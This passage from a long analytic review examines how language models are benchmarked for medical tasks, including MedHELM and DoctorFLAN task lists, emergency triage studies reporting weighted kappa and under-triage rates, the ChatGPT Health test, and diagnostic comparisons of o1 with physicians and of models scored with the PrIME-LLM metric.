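This comparison exaggerates the change, because LM Arena's 224 models include many weak ones and MedHELM's nine were all strong. A fairer comparison ranks only the six models for which the paper gives both positions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then falls from fourth to sixth, GPT-4o, which supposedly dropped 24 points, rises from sixth to fifth, and o3-mini rises from fifth to second. The order still changes, which supports MedHELM's conclusion, but six models are too few to show how misleading general rankings are.

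Newer models have since joined the leaderboard. According to Good Judgment's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a page for a forecasting question, GPT-5 led on 5 February 2026 with a win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini with 0.697. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier 0.66 because the models were compared against a different set of rivals. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and that Stanford plans no new evaluations for its official leaderboards. These presumably include MedHELM's, in which case the newest models would have no official MedHELM score.

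### DoctorFLAN: 22 tasks from the phases of a visit

In *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) in China made their list by following a patient's care from beginning to end. Sixteen medical experts divided a doctor's work into four phases and named 22 tasks: one before diagnosis (triage), ten during diagnosis, nine during treatment and two afterwards. Doctors from 13 large hospitals then rated how much a language model would help with each task. Most tasks scored above 4 out of 5 across the 71 valid replies, and no more than five doctors suggested any one additional task.

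The resulting test, DoctorFLAN-*test*, has 25 questions per task, 550 in all. Treatment accounts for 225 of them, or 41%. There are separate questions on choosing medicines, adjusting treatment, anticipating complications and deciding whether to operate. In MedHELM, the two benchmarks for planning treatments make up about 5% of the overall average. They contain 1,024 test items, more than DoctorFLAN-*test* has on treatment, but a model could fail all of them with little effect on its ranking.

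Thinking in phases also led to a second test, DotaBench, with 74 conversations that physicians adapted from real medical records. Each conversation has three questions, each building on the one before. This format more closely reflects how an early mistake, such as never asking about sildenafil, affects later advice.

The two lists also classify similar tasks as different kinds of work. "Triage" in DoctorFLAN means recommending a hospital department for a patient's symptoms. The doctors in the survey considered it one of the most useful tasks for a model, which Xie and colleagues attribute partly to its relatively low medical risk. For the man at home with chest pain, triage means deciding whether to call an ambulance, and the risk is high. The closest task in MedHELM to DoctorFLAN's triage is the referral to an ear, nose and throat specialist, which is classified as administration.

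Because DoctorFLAN separates the phases, it can show where a model is weakest. GPT-4 scored 8.00 out of 10 on triage, 8.41 on diagnosis, 8.28 on treatment and 9.04 on follow-up. Triage was therefore its weakest phase, though with only 25 questions the difference may be chance. Xie and colleagues report that all models did worse in diagnosis and treatment than in the phases before and after, but their scores for the best models do not show this pattern.

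DoctorFLAN has a better task list than MedHELM, which gives treatment little weight. But MedHELM is more realistic because it includes real patient records. Most of DoctorFLAN's raw material came from exam questions, an online medical encyclopedia and existing datasets, and GPT-4 rewrote the answers. GPT-4 also graded the models and gave itself the highest score. Human graders, who assessed six of the models, put it first too, so favouritism probably didn't decide the ranking.

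*BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)*, for example, divides clinical work differently, covering 20 clinical applications in six stages of care. None of these lists is the correct one, and a claim that a model "covers clinical tasks" means little unless it specifies which list was used.

### What the reviewers may have missed

The clinicians who reviewed MedHELM's list came from four institutions. According to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), they worked at Stanford Health Care or had trained in the same Stanford master's programme in clinical informatics. People with that background probably know more about software than most clinicians, and less about clinics with no laboratory on site and no specialist to refer patients to. MedHELM's benchmarks do include care plans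 from Nigeria and counselling conversations from India, but the list itself had no comparable outside review.

The most obvious omission from the list is the patient who types symptoms into a chatbot with nobody to check the reply. MedHELM names the people who perform the tasks in each category, and they are always professionals, such as clinicians, researchers and administrators. Some benchmarks use health questions from the public, but the list treats answering them as professional work.

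The 30 decision-support tasks also don't include setting or checking a dose for a particular patient. "Perform medical calculations" comes closest, and the makers say that MedCalc-Bench measures dosage accuracy, but the examples they give are risk and severity scores. The paper describes the reviewers as practising physicians, and a hospital pharmacist would probably have noticed that no task covered the enoxaparin order.

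Reviewers who rate a list against their routine work will also tend to overlook tasks that exist only because the software does. For example, before language models, an oncologist with a question about a patient's diabetes might have phoned a colleague, and no program placed orders in a patient's record on its own. Someone who looked for such tasks in a log of real requests would find them.

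## Triage: deciding how urgently a patient needs care

An emergency department can't treat people in the order they arrive, so a nurse or doctor first rates how urgent each case is. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with 1 the most urgent. The test prompt in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) summarises the rules: a life-threatening condition is level 1, and high risk, severe distress or a need for immediate stabilisation is level 2. Levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need: several for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. These three levels therefore measure expected workload more than danger. The man with chest pain would normally be rated level 2 before anyone had done an ECG.

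### Seven models and 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki

The largest test so far used 39,375 emergency visits to AHEPA University General Hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, from June 2024 to July 2025. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) turned each visit into a short, anonymous case in English with the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the physician had recorded them. Seven models then gave each case an ESI level, one of 15 hospital destinations, and a yes or no on admission. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned when the patient arrived.

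Nedos and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This compares the model's disagreements with those one would expect if somebody dealt out the same ratings to patients at random:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the size of each error is squared, an error of three levels counts nine times as much as an error of one.

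Suppose the physicians rate ten patients and put two at level 2, six at level 3 and two at level 4. Model A rates both level 2 patients as 3 and agrees on the other eight, so its average squared difference is 2/10 = 0.2. The average expected by chance comes from pairing each of the physicians' ten ratings with each of model A's ten (eight 3s and two 4s). The squared differences across those 100 pairs add up to 60, an average of 0.6, so kappa is 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 0.67.

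Model B rates the level 2 patients correctly but rates both level 4 patients as level 3. Like model A, it agrees with the physicians on eight patients out of ten and has a kappa of 0.67. But model A's errors leave two high-risk patients in the queue, while model B's only move two patients with minor problems further up it.

The table gives the results from Thessaloniki. A negative mean difference means that the model chose more urgent levels than the physicians did.

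| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Mean difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

The paper's abstract, unlike its table, gives the best raw accuracy as 61.7% and lists the same kappa for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek. By either set of figures, the best models reached what Nedos and colleagues call moderate agreement, and none came near the 0.80 they regard as strong. DeepSeek's leading score also excludes nearly a tenth of the patients because its answers for them were in an unusable format, which would count as failures in a working emergency department.

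Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 Instant chose the same urgency level as the physicians about equally often, but Gemini's kappa was more than twice as high. When Gemini was wrong, it presumably still put sicker patients ahead of healthier ones most of the time.

Nedos and colleagues don't give rates of under-triage or over-triage. They interpret the negative differences as a general tendency to over-triage, although in a note to the table they call them "higher triage scores", which would mean less urgent on this scale. The mean difference can't replace the two rates, because opposite errors cancel out. GPT-5 Instant, for example, has the mean closest to zero but the worst kappa. A rough estimate for DeepSeek, assuming each error was a single level, is that it over-triaged about 31% of patients and under-triaged about 9%. If it over-triaged some patients by two levels, it under-triaged more than 9%.

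### Agreement with a physician and safety

Nedos and colleagues did not follow up the patients, so these figures don't measure outcomes. If a physician rated a woman with early sepsis as a 4, a model would lose marks for correctly rating her as a 2 and gain marks for repeating the physician's dangerous mistake. The paper also doesn't report how often two of the 25 physicians would have agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how far 0.467 is below a realistic maximum. The models were at a disadvantage because they had only a few lines of text, while the physicians could see the patient.

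Emergency medicine tolerates over-triage more than under-triage. Trauma systems aim to under-triage at most 5% of patients and accept over-triage of up to 35%, according to *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025). People often miss the under-triage target too. A review that Gaber and colleagues cite found that 14% to 34% of patients were under-triaged before they reached hospital.

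A score that penalizes under-triage and over-triage equally can be high even when a model misses many emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three consumer chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems. Weighted kappa, which measured agreement with the reference triage levels, was between 0.84 and 0.92. But of the 50 questions that needed immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Kappa could still be high because the models had another 100 questions on which to agree with the reference, and because errors of one level reduced the score only slightly.

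Errors may be most common for the most urgent patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested patient-facing triage tools on 10,030 cases and found that under-triage was concentrated among patients at level 1, the most urgent. One of these patients was a man in his sixties with worsening back pain, whose record also mentioned leg weakness and loss of bowel control, signs of pressure on the spinal nerves. The system diagnosed low back pain and put him at level 3.

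An evaluation needs to report both under-triage and over-triage rates for each level of urgency, because a program can avoid all under-triage by sending everybody to hospital. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11% for six models on 50 test cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. A program that always answered "emergency" would have scored 50% on those cases without under-triaging anyone.

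### Other tasks on the same patients

The models' ranking in Thessaloniki changed with the task. Claude Sonnet 4 came third at triage but first at predicting admission (kappa about 0.46) and at choosing a destination, where it matched the physicians for 67.1% of patients (kappa 0.619). Grok was among the weakest at triage (kappa 0.261) but reached 0.580 on destinations. Most destinations depend on the organ involved, so an eye complaint usually belongs in ophthalmology however urgent it is. The shock room and the fast track for minor cases depend on urgency, and even Claude did badly on those two.

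GPT-5 Thinking rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, if Nedos and colleagues interpreted the sign of the difference correctly. When deciding on admission, however, it wrongly chose discharge more often than it wrongly chose to admit. It made both judgments about a patient in the same reply, yet an evaluator who found it cautious at triage would have been wrong to expect caution about admission.

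Gaber and colleagues make a similar comparison with 2,000 emergency cases from MIMIC, the collection of real hospital records. They asked three Claude models for an ESI level, a type of specialist and a diagnosis for each case. They also tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that first searched 30 million research abstracts. The table shows the models' accuracy when they were given the patient's symptoms and initial vital signs.

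| Model | Urgency, exact level | Urgency, exact or one level too urgent | Specialist | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 65.8% | 77.2% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.4% | 82.4% | 78.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.7% | 74.6% | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.0% | 66.2% | 78.0% | 67.5% |

Referral's higher percentages don't show that it is easier than triage, because the models could name three specialists but only one urgency level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the reference answers for specialists and judged the diagnoses, though clinicians checked samples of both.

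Comparing models within a column is safer. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model, was within one point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on specialist referral and within three on diagnosis. It was 16 points behind on urgency, with one level of over-triage allowed. A hospital that tested only referral and diagnosis would have seen little reason to prefer the larger model.

The best system also differs between the two urgency columns. Adding the search raised exact accuracy by about one point, but it also raised the share of answers outside the more lenient range from 18% to 23%. Those answers were either under-triage or over-triage by two levels or more. The search therefore probably made errors slightly rarer but more dangerous, which would have appeared as an improvement on a symmetric score.

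### When members of the public supply the facts

Patients now do some triage themselves with chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was wanting information before deciding whether to see a professional.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use in a randomized study from the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios describing an illness at home, along with details of lifestyle and medical history. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios. Participants got help from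 GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the NHS's.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was less often than the control group.

Those widely quoted figures are for diagnosis, and the drop was smaller for judging urgency. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. For Llama 3, the drop could have been due to chance. The models were therefore mediocre at triage even when given all the facts, and results were worse when laypeople used them. All four groups, including the control group, tended to underestimate the urgency.

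Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see where information got lost. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

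Even more information was lost after the model answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, but participants left roughly half of those suggestions out of their final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions, about a third of which were right, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

The participants were not ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this will automatically help real users. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, also expects better models and thinks the decisive test will be real-world triage, where human clinicians still do better. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the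 patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether Britain's health service should teach people how to use chatbots. Training might help people describe their symptoms more fully, but it is less likely to help someone with no medical knowledge choose between two plausible suggestions.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and two days later a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results or examination findings as well. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and remarks by friends or family, and collected 960 answers. In each answer, the tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing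 one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). It was most accurate in the middle of the scale, correctly triaging 93.0% of cases that could wait for weeks. It over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home, mostly by one level, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

Those 64 answers come from only four vignettes about two patients, one with an asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis and a tear in the aorta, the tool never under-triaged. The 51.6% is therefore not an estimate for emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognises classic emergencies but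 does less well when the danger depends on how the illness is progressing.

Details that should have made no difference sometimes changed the system's response. A remark such as a friend's reassurance raised the share of borderline cases with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of the answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In a case where a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results.

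OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it keeps updating the model. In June, OpenAI said its new free default model matched its best models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). OpenAI did not address the asthma case in either statement.

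*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed reply. Under the original prompt, models had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six other models on the same four emergency vignettes in several formats. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the message sounded like a patient, they under-triaged 50% of the time if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose a letter.

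All the free-text "errors" were one level too low. Typically, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", so the graders recorded this as 24 to 48 hours. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation corrects the models' triage. The larger replication did not support this, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the claim.

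They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show that its errors came from the format. For the asthma patient, the six models recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 answers when the case gave only symptoms, even with the original prompt. A physician on the team considered a less urgent answer appropriate for this patient, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay. If physicians disagree about the reference standard, part of the under-triage rate reflects their disagreement.

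### Complete cases and missing facts

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, July 2026) argued that tests like most of these are weak evidence of whether a model can safely triage patients on its own. Missing a catastrophic condition is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so safe triage depends on ruling out dangerous conditions, even unlikely ones. The patient may not have mentioned the fact that reveals such a condition. A benchmark supplies that fact, so it can't show whether the model would have asked for it.

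In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life, which would suggest a bleed around the brain. The chatbot recommends routine follow-up without asking about either symptom.

They also object to studies in real clinics and hospitals. In one trial, a conversational system took histories from 100 patients, but only after staff had established that none of them needed emergency care. The next section covers an experiment in which a model outperformed emergency physicians, but that experiment used notes that clinicians had already written.

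In August, Hua and colleagues reported results from CARE-Bench, a set of 500 cases in which the patient gives the facts in up to three stages. They tested 11 models on 123 of these cases and checked what each model advised at every stage. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers did so, even after the models were told to be brief, safe and focused on action. Some of the other answers may have been harmless, because the scoring assigned one action to each answer, and an answer can both ask a question and recommend a doctor. Asking still matters a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors who had only the referral letter and the patient's history reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

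Sivanathan and colleagues go further, writing that, for a model, what is absent "exerts no force on its confidence". They cite 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models rarely recognised that they couldn't yet decide. The rate at which they did so rose only from 5.2% with a complete history to 13.8% with a fifth of the information. Models' stated confidence does seem to be of little use. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence every time, and the messages describing those emergencies contained all the necessary facts.

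But the claim is too strong. ChatGPT Health was more cautious when it had less information. It over-triaged 95.3% of the non-urgent cases that gave only symptoms, compared with 34.4% of those that included test results. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. But the replication also found more under-triage on cases without test results, so the evidence is mixed. A model may handle a missing blood test better than a missing symptom because the absence of any test results is easy to detect. It can ask whether a headache started suddenly only if it first identifies that possibility.

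Testing a model on complete cases is still useful, mainly for ruling models out. If a model under-triages an asthma attack when it has every relevant fact, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a patient's vague account. A good result on complete cases doesn't show that the model will work well with patients. Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on corresponding exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same models. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

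Sivanathan and colleagues propose tests with simulated patients who hold back information, but want developers to prove first that the simulation predicts results with real people. The Oxford study shows why this is necessary. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the simulated participants chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human result, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated patients also don't forget or misread advice the way people do, so a simulation would not reproduce much of what went wrong after the models had answered.

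Better questioning seems to help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomized study of 13,917 people in which systems that systematically interviewed people about their symptoms outperformed ordinary chats led by the user. The study measured diagnostic accuracy, mostly for everyday illnesses, so it doesn't show whether the same interviews would catch a rare emergency in time.

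## Diagnosis: different results at different stages of a case

In the Science paper *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with hundreds of physicians. They ran six experiments, five with written cases and one with the records of real emergency patients. The models did better than the physicians overall, but their lead varied widely between tasks.

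| Cases | Task | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine | List possible diagnoses; choose the next test | True diagnosis on the list in 78.3%; right test in 87.5% of 136 cases | Less accurate than the model on a subset of 101 cases |
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Write up the reasoning | Full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups | Full marks on 28 of 80 (fully trained) and 16 of 72 (residents) |
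| 5 management cases | Answer questions about what to do next | Median score 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Name diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and next steps | Median score 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test | Slightly better than GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more |
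| 76 emergency patients | List up to five diagnoses at three points in the visit | 67.1% to 81.6% | 50.0% to 78.9% |

The model put the true diagnosis first in 52% of the case conferences, which are among the hardest diagnostic puzzles in medicine. It may have seen some of these cases in training, but its accuracy was not significantly lower on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%) than on earlier ones (79.8%).

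The physicians' scores on the written cases come from earlier studies, so different people graded the physicians and the model at different times. On the six unpublished cases, the model's lead of about 20 points over physicians without AI could be due to chance (P = 0.055).

The model had no clear advantage on the measure most relevant to safety. For 18 of the teaching cases, an earlier study had listed "cannot-miss" diagnoses, dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider, such as an aortic tear in a patient with chest pain. Given only triage information, the model named a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than physicians or GPT-4. In about a quarter of the cases, it named 62% or fewer. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a real advantage, but a model can evidently write up its reasoning almost perfectly and still omit dangerous conditions.

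A critic writing as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring favours long answers. One management question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. In one of the case conferences, the graders rated the model's plan "helpful" even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease.

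This is a good reason not to treat the 89% score as a measure of sound judgment. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 also tends to write at length yet scored only 42% on the same management cases. Brodeur accepts the underlying point. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur says that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

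### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the most convincing of the six because the models and the physicians worked from the same records and could list at most five diagnoses each. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the procedure. The researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and copied each record as it stood at three points. At triage, the record contained little more than the nurse's note, the main complaint and the vital signs. The later versions added doctors' notes, laboratory results and written reports of scans.

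Two internists and two models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, each wrote a list of diagnoses at every point. A program put the lists into the same format, and two other internists graded them without knowing where each list came from. The graders used the Bond scale, which runs from 0 to 5, with 5 for a list that contains the exact diagnosis. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

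| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 produced a good list of possible diagnoses for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, the counts were 62 for o1 and 60 for the better physician. The model's lead was therefore larger at triage, when the record contained less information, which is encouraging for its use as an early second opinion.

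A nurse had already questioned these patients, so this result is consistent with the evidence that models handle missing facts badly. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis and the nurse's urgency rating. By admission, the record also contained the treating doctors' assessments and plans. The 81.6% therefore partly measures how well the model reads other people's conclusions, although the two comparison physicians saw the same records.

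The 67.1% also does not measure how well o1 performs triage, because nobody asked it to rate urgency. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions tend to centre on urgency, where the patient should go and immediate treatment, rather than on diagnostic accuracy. Their sample contained only patients admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The man with chest pain could not have been included if an emergency doctor had diagnosed reflux and sent him home.

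The models in these experiments worked only from text, so they could not look at a scan or see how distressed a patient was. They also worked alone, so the results don't show how a doctor would perform with o1's help. The cases came mostly from internal and emergency medicine and did not cover surgical decisions or most other specialties. In the emergency experiment, the comparison physicians were internists rather than emergency specialists.

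Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, adds that the paper doesn't analyze the patients for whom the model failed. At triage, it failed for 25 patients. If their true diagnoses were mostly mild, o1 may be quite safe as a second opinion, but if several had a tear in the aorta, an average of 67.1% would offer little reassurance.

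### Twenty-one models and five stages

Seventeen days before the Science paper, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) published a much less favourable result in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, in JAMA Network Open. They tested 21 models, from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette follows a case in order through differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis and management, with miscellaneous reasoning questions along the way. The models answered every question three times, for a total of 16,254 responses.

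The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. They were generally most accurate on final diagnosis and least accurate on differential diagnosis, where their failure rate (the share of questions not answered fully correctly) often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open, and that nobody should rely on the models to advise patients without supervision.

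The failure rate depends heavily on a strict scoring rule. The questions ask for all the answers that apply, and a response counts as fully correct only if it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. A differential requires a separate judgment about each condition listed, while a final diagnosis is usually a single choice.

Suppose a differential question has ten options, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with a probability of 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.20. Its failure rate is 80%. On a final diagnosis that needs only one such judgment, the same model would fail 15% of the time. The strict rule can therefore create a large gap between the stages even if the model is equally good at both. (The ten options and the 85% are invented, and real errors are rarely independent.)

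Strict scoring explains only part of the difference between stages. Rao and colleagues also fitted a regression to accuracy on individual questions, which apparently gives credit for partly correct answers. Compared with questions about tests, accuracy was 13 points higher on final diagnoses and 8 points lower on differentials, a gap of 21 points between the two. Models therefore seem to be worse at the earlier stage, but by much less than a failure rate above 80% suggests.

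Some of those 21 points must come from the test results, which the reader sees only after answering the differential question. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* shows the effect of such results using one measure at both stages, the share of cases in which the model's main diagnosis was right. On 104 difficult cases, the best models were right in 40% to 42% with only the history and examination, and in 54% to 56% once they also had basic laboratory and imaging results.

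No clinicians took Rao and colleagues' test, so it can't show that doctors produce better differential diagnoses than the models. The failure rate also doesn't distinguish models that name too few conditions from those that name too many. Only naming too few would support the claim about premature collapse, and it is the more dangerous error if the missing condition is serious. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the newer models probably performed below their best.

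The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they use different standards for a good differential. Suppose the right list for the man with chest pain is heart attack, clot in the lung, tear in the aorta and acid reflux, and a model leaves out the tear. On the Bond scale, it gets full marks because its list includes heart attack, which he had. Under Rao and colleagues' rule it fails, but it would also have failed for leaving out acid reflux. Neither score measures whether a model reliably includes the conditions that could kill the patient, which is the most important thing to check when evaluating the safety of a differential.

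### The area of a polygon as a score

Rao and colleagues wanted a single number that would expose a weak stage, which an average can hide. To calculate their PrIME-LLM score (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs), they plot a model's accuracy on each of the five question types on a separate axis of a radar plot and join the points to form a polygon. The score is the polygon's area divided by the area for a model with perfect accuracy on all five types.

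Each pair of neighbouring axes forms a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies. For accuracies *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, in order around the plot, the score is therefore

PrIME-LLM = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5

For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 at four stages and 0.2 at the fifth has an average accuracy of 0.76. Three of the products are 0.81 and the two that involve the weak stage are 0.18, so the model's score is 2.79 / 5, or about 0.56.

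Most of the fall from 0.76 to 0.56 occurs because the formula multiplies accuracies together, not because of the weak stage. A model with an accuracy of 0.76 at every stage would still score only 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58, which is 0.02 more than the unbalanced model.

The formula can even give an unbalanced model a higher score than a balanced one. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.4 on differentials and on tests and 1.0 on everything else, which again averages 0.76. If the axes follow the order of the case, the two weak stages are neighbours, and the score is (0.16 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.59, higher than the perfectly balanced model's 0.58. If the weak stages were differentials and final diagnosis, which are not neighbours, the score would be 0.52. The score therefore depends on the order of the axes, and it penalises two weak stages less when they are neighbours, such as differentials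 and tests, where Rao and colleagues found the most consistent deficits.

In practice, the PrIME-LLM score mostly reproduces overall accuracy. The two measures rank the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order). PrIME-LLM scores ranged more widely, from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for accuracy. Squaring the two accuracy figures gives a similar range, 0.66 to 0.81.

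The formula suggests that differentials received partial credit in the accuracy scores. Without partial credit, a failure rate of 80% would mean an accuracy of 0.2, and a model with that accuracy could score at most 0.68 even with perfect results elsewhere. Grok 4 scored 0.78. An evaluator worried about one weak stage would learn more from the five separate accuracies, or from the lowest of them, than from the area.

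### How a new fact should change a judgment

A doctor also has to revise a differential as new facts arrive. Medical schools test this with the script concordance test, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) describe in *Script Concordance Tests*. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information. The candidate rates how the information affects the hypothesis, typically on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

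These questions have no single right answer, so the score depends on how a panel of experts answered. For the man with chest pain, the hypothesis might be a tear in the aorta, and the new fact might be that his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than the other. Suppose six of ten experts answer +2, three answer +1 and one answers 0. Under the usual scoring, +2 earns a full point because it is the most popular answer, +1 earns 3/6 of a point, 0 earns 1/6, and the negative answers earn nothing.

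McCoy and colleagues turned this format into a benchmark for language models, published first as a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and then in NEJM AI in 2025. The benchmark has 750 questions from ten collections, nine of which had not been public, so models are less likely to have memorised the questions. The comparison group consisted of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained physicians.

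The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models matched or beat students on several of the collections but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully trained physicians.

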